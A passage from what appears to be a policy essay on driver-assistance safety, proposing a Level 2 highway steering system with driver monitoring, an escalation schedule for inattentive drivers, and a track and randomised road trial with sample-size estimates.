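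The criticism shows that Tesla hasn't proved its claim, but it doesn't show that FSD causes more crashes. Markey and Blumenthal ask NHTSA to collect mileage, road type, crash severity and the data behind any public safety claim. Outsiders could use that information to check claims on either side.

### One highway system, from sensor to stop

The following design is for a Level 2 system on divided highways. Its numbers are proposals, and the steering schedule is the least tested part.

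- **Sensors.** One cabin camera faces the driver, and another near the mirror has a view of the hands. The wheel senses touch. Radar and cameras cover the front, sides and rear.
- **Starting conditions.** The driver is belted, emergency braking is on, the camera has a clear view of the eyes, and the car detects no drowsiness or alcohol. A driver whose eyes the camera can't read uses the equally demanding alternative.
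- **Speed.** The automated steering works up to the posted limit, but never above the speed at which independent tests show that the car can avoid a stopped vehicle at night. Until a carmaker proves more, that speed is 62 mph. Euro NCAP already tests cruise control against stationary vehicles at up to about 80 mph. Above the proven speed, or in a work zone, the driver steers alone.
- **The driver's task.** The driver shares the steering with the car and takes it over completely for five minutes in every twenty.
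- **Attention rule.** The car combines a 2-second attention buffer with a count of all time spent looking away.

The next table shows what happens when a driver traveling at 62 mph looks down and never responds. The car first slows by 1 meter per second each second, then at three times that rate.

| Time after looking away | What the car does | Distance traveled by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Gives a sound and a vibration | 180 ft |
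| 5 s | Strengthens both, turns on the hazard lights and starts to slow | 450 ft |
| 10 s | Calls for help and brakes to a stop, on the shoulder if the way is clear | 870 ft |
| 18 s | Stands still | 1,150 ft |

Under the original UN text, a car could wait 18 seconds before it began to slow. Acting sooner raises the risk of an unnecessary stop, so the driver must be able to clear the warning either by looking steadily at the road or, in case the camera has misread the driver's eyes, by steering by hand for several seconds. After an automatic stop, the automated steering stays off for the rest of the trip. The car saves the last 30 seconds of data and reports the event to its maker, which publishes its crash and mileage totals.

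The speed limit on the San Antonio highway was 70 mph, so this car would have gone no faster than 62 mph with automated steering. At that speed, braking alone should have kept it from hitting the Honda, whether or not the driver looked up.

### The trial

The first stage should take place on a test track. Drivers would use either this system or a current hands-free one for at least half an hour, then encounter an unexpected soft obstacle. Emergency braking would be disabled so that the test measures only what the driver and monitor achieve together. On Volvo's track, 28% of drivers hit the obstacle. About 70 drivers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from that rate to 10%. Showing that 99% of drivers avoid the obstacle would take about 300 drivers without a collision.

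In the second stage, on public roads, a carmaker would use software to assign volunteers' cars at random to one of three groups: crash-avoidance features with no automated steering, its current partial automation, or the new system. Researchers would count every highway crash that deployed an airbag, whether or not the automation was on at the time. They would then not have to argue about whether to count crashes in which the automation was on within the last 5 seconds or the last 30, and the automation would not look safe just because people use it on easy roads.

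The number of crashes needed in the comparison group, for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

7.84 × (1 + 1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (ln 0.8)² ≈ 350.

If such a crash happens once every million highway miles, each of the three groups has to drive about 350 million miles, for a total of just over a billion. At 5,000 highway miles per car per year, a fleet the size of the one in NHTSA's BlueCruise analysis would take about 20 months to reach that total. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare this way, which is one reason the track stage is necessary.

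A large carmaker can reach a billion hands-free miles. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise drivers did so in five years. But without a randomly chosen comparison group, those miles can't show whether BlueCruise made anyone safer.

Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide what each result would mean and when they would stop early for safety. They should also track false warnings for each group of drivers, how often people switch the system off, and whether other vehicles hit cars that have stopped automatically. To call the new system a safety feature, the carmaker would have to show that it leads to fewer crashes than driving without automated steering, not just fewer than its current automation. To sell it as a harmless convenience, the carmaker would have to rule out an increase in crashes of more than,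 say, 10%, which takes nearly four times as many miles. If the new system's drivers crash more, the carmaker should withdraw the automated steering and keep the automatic braking.
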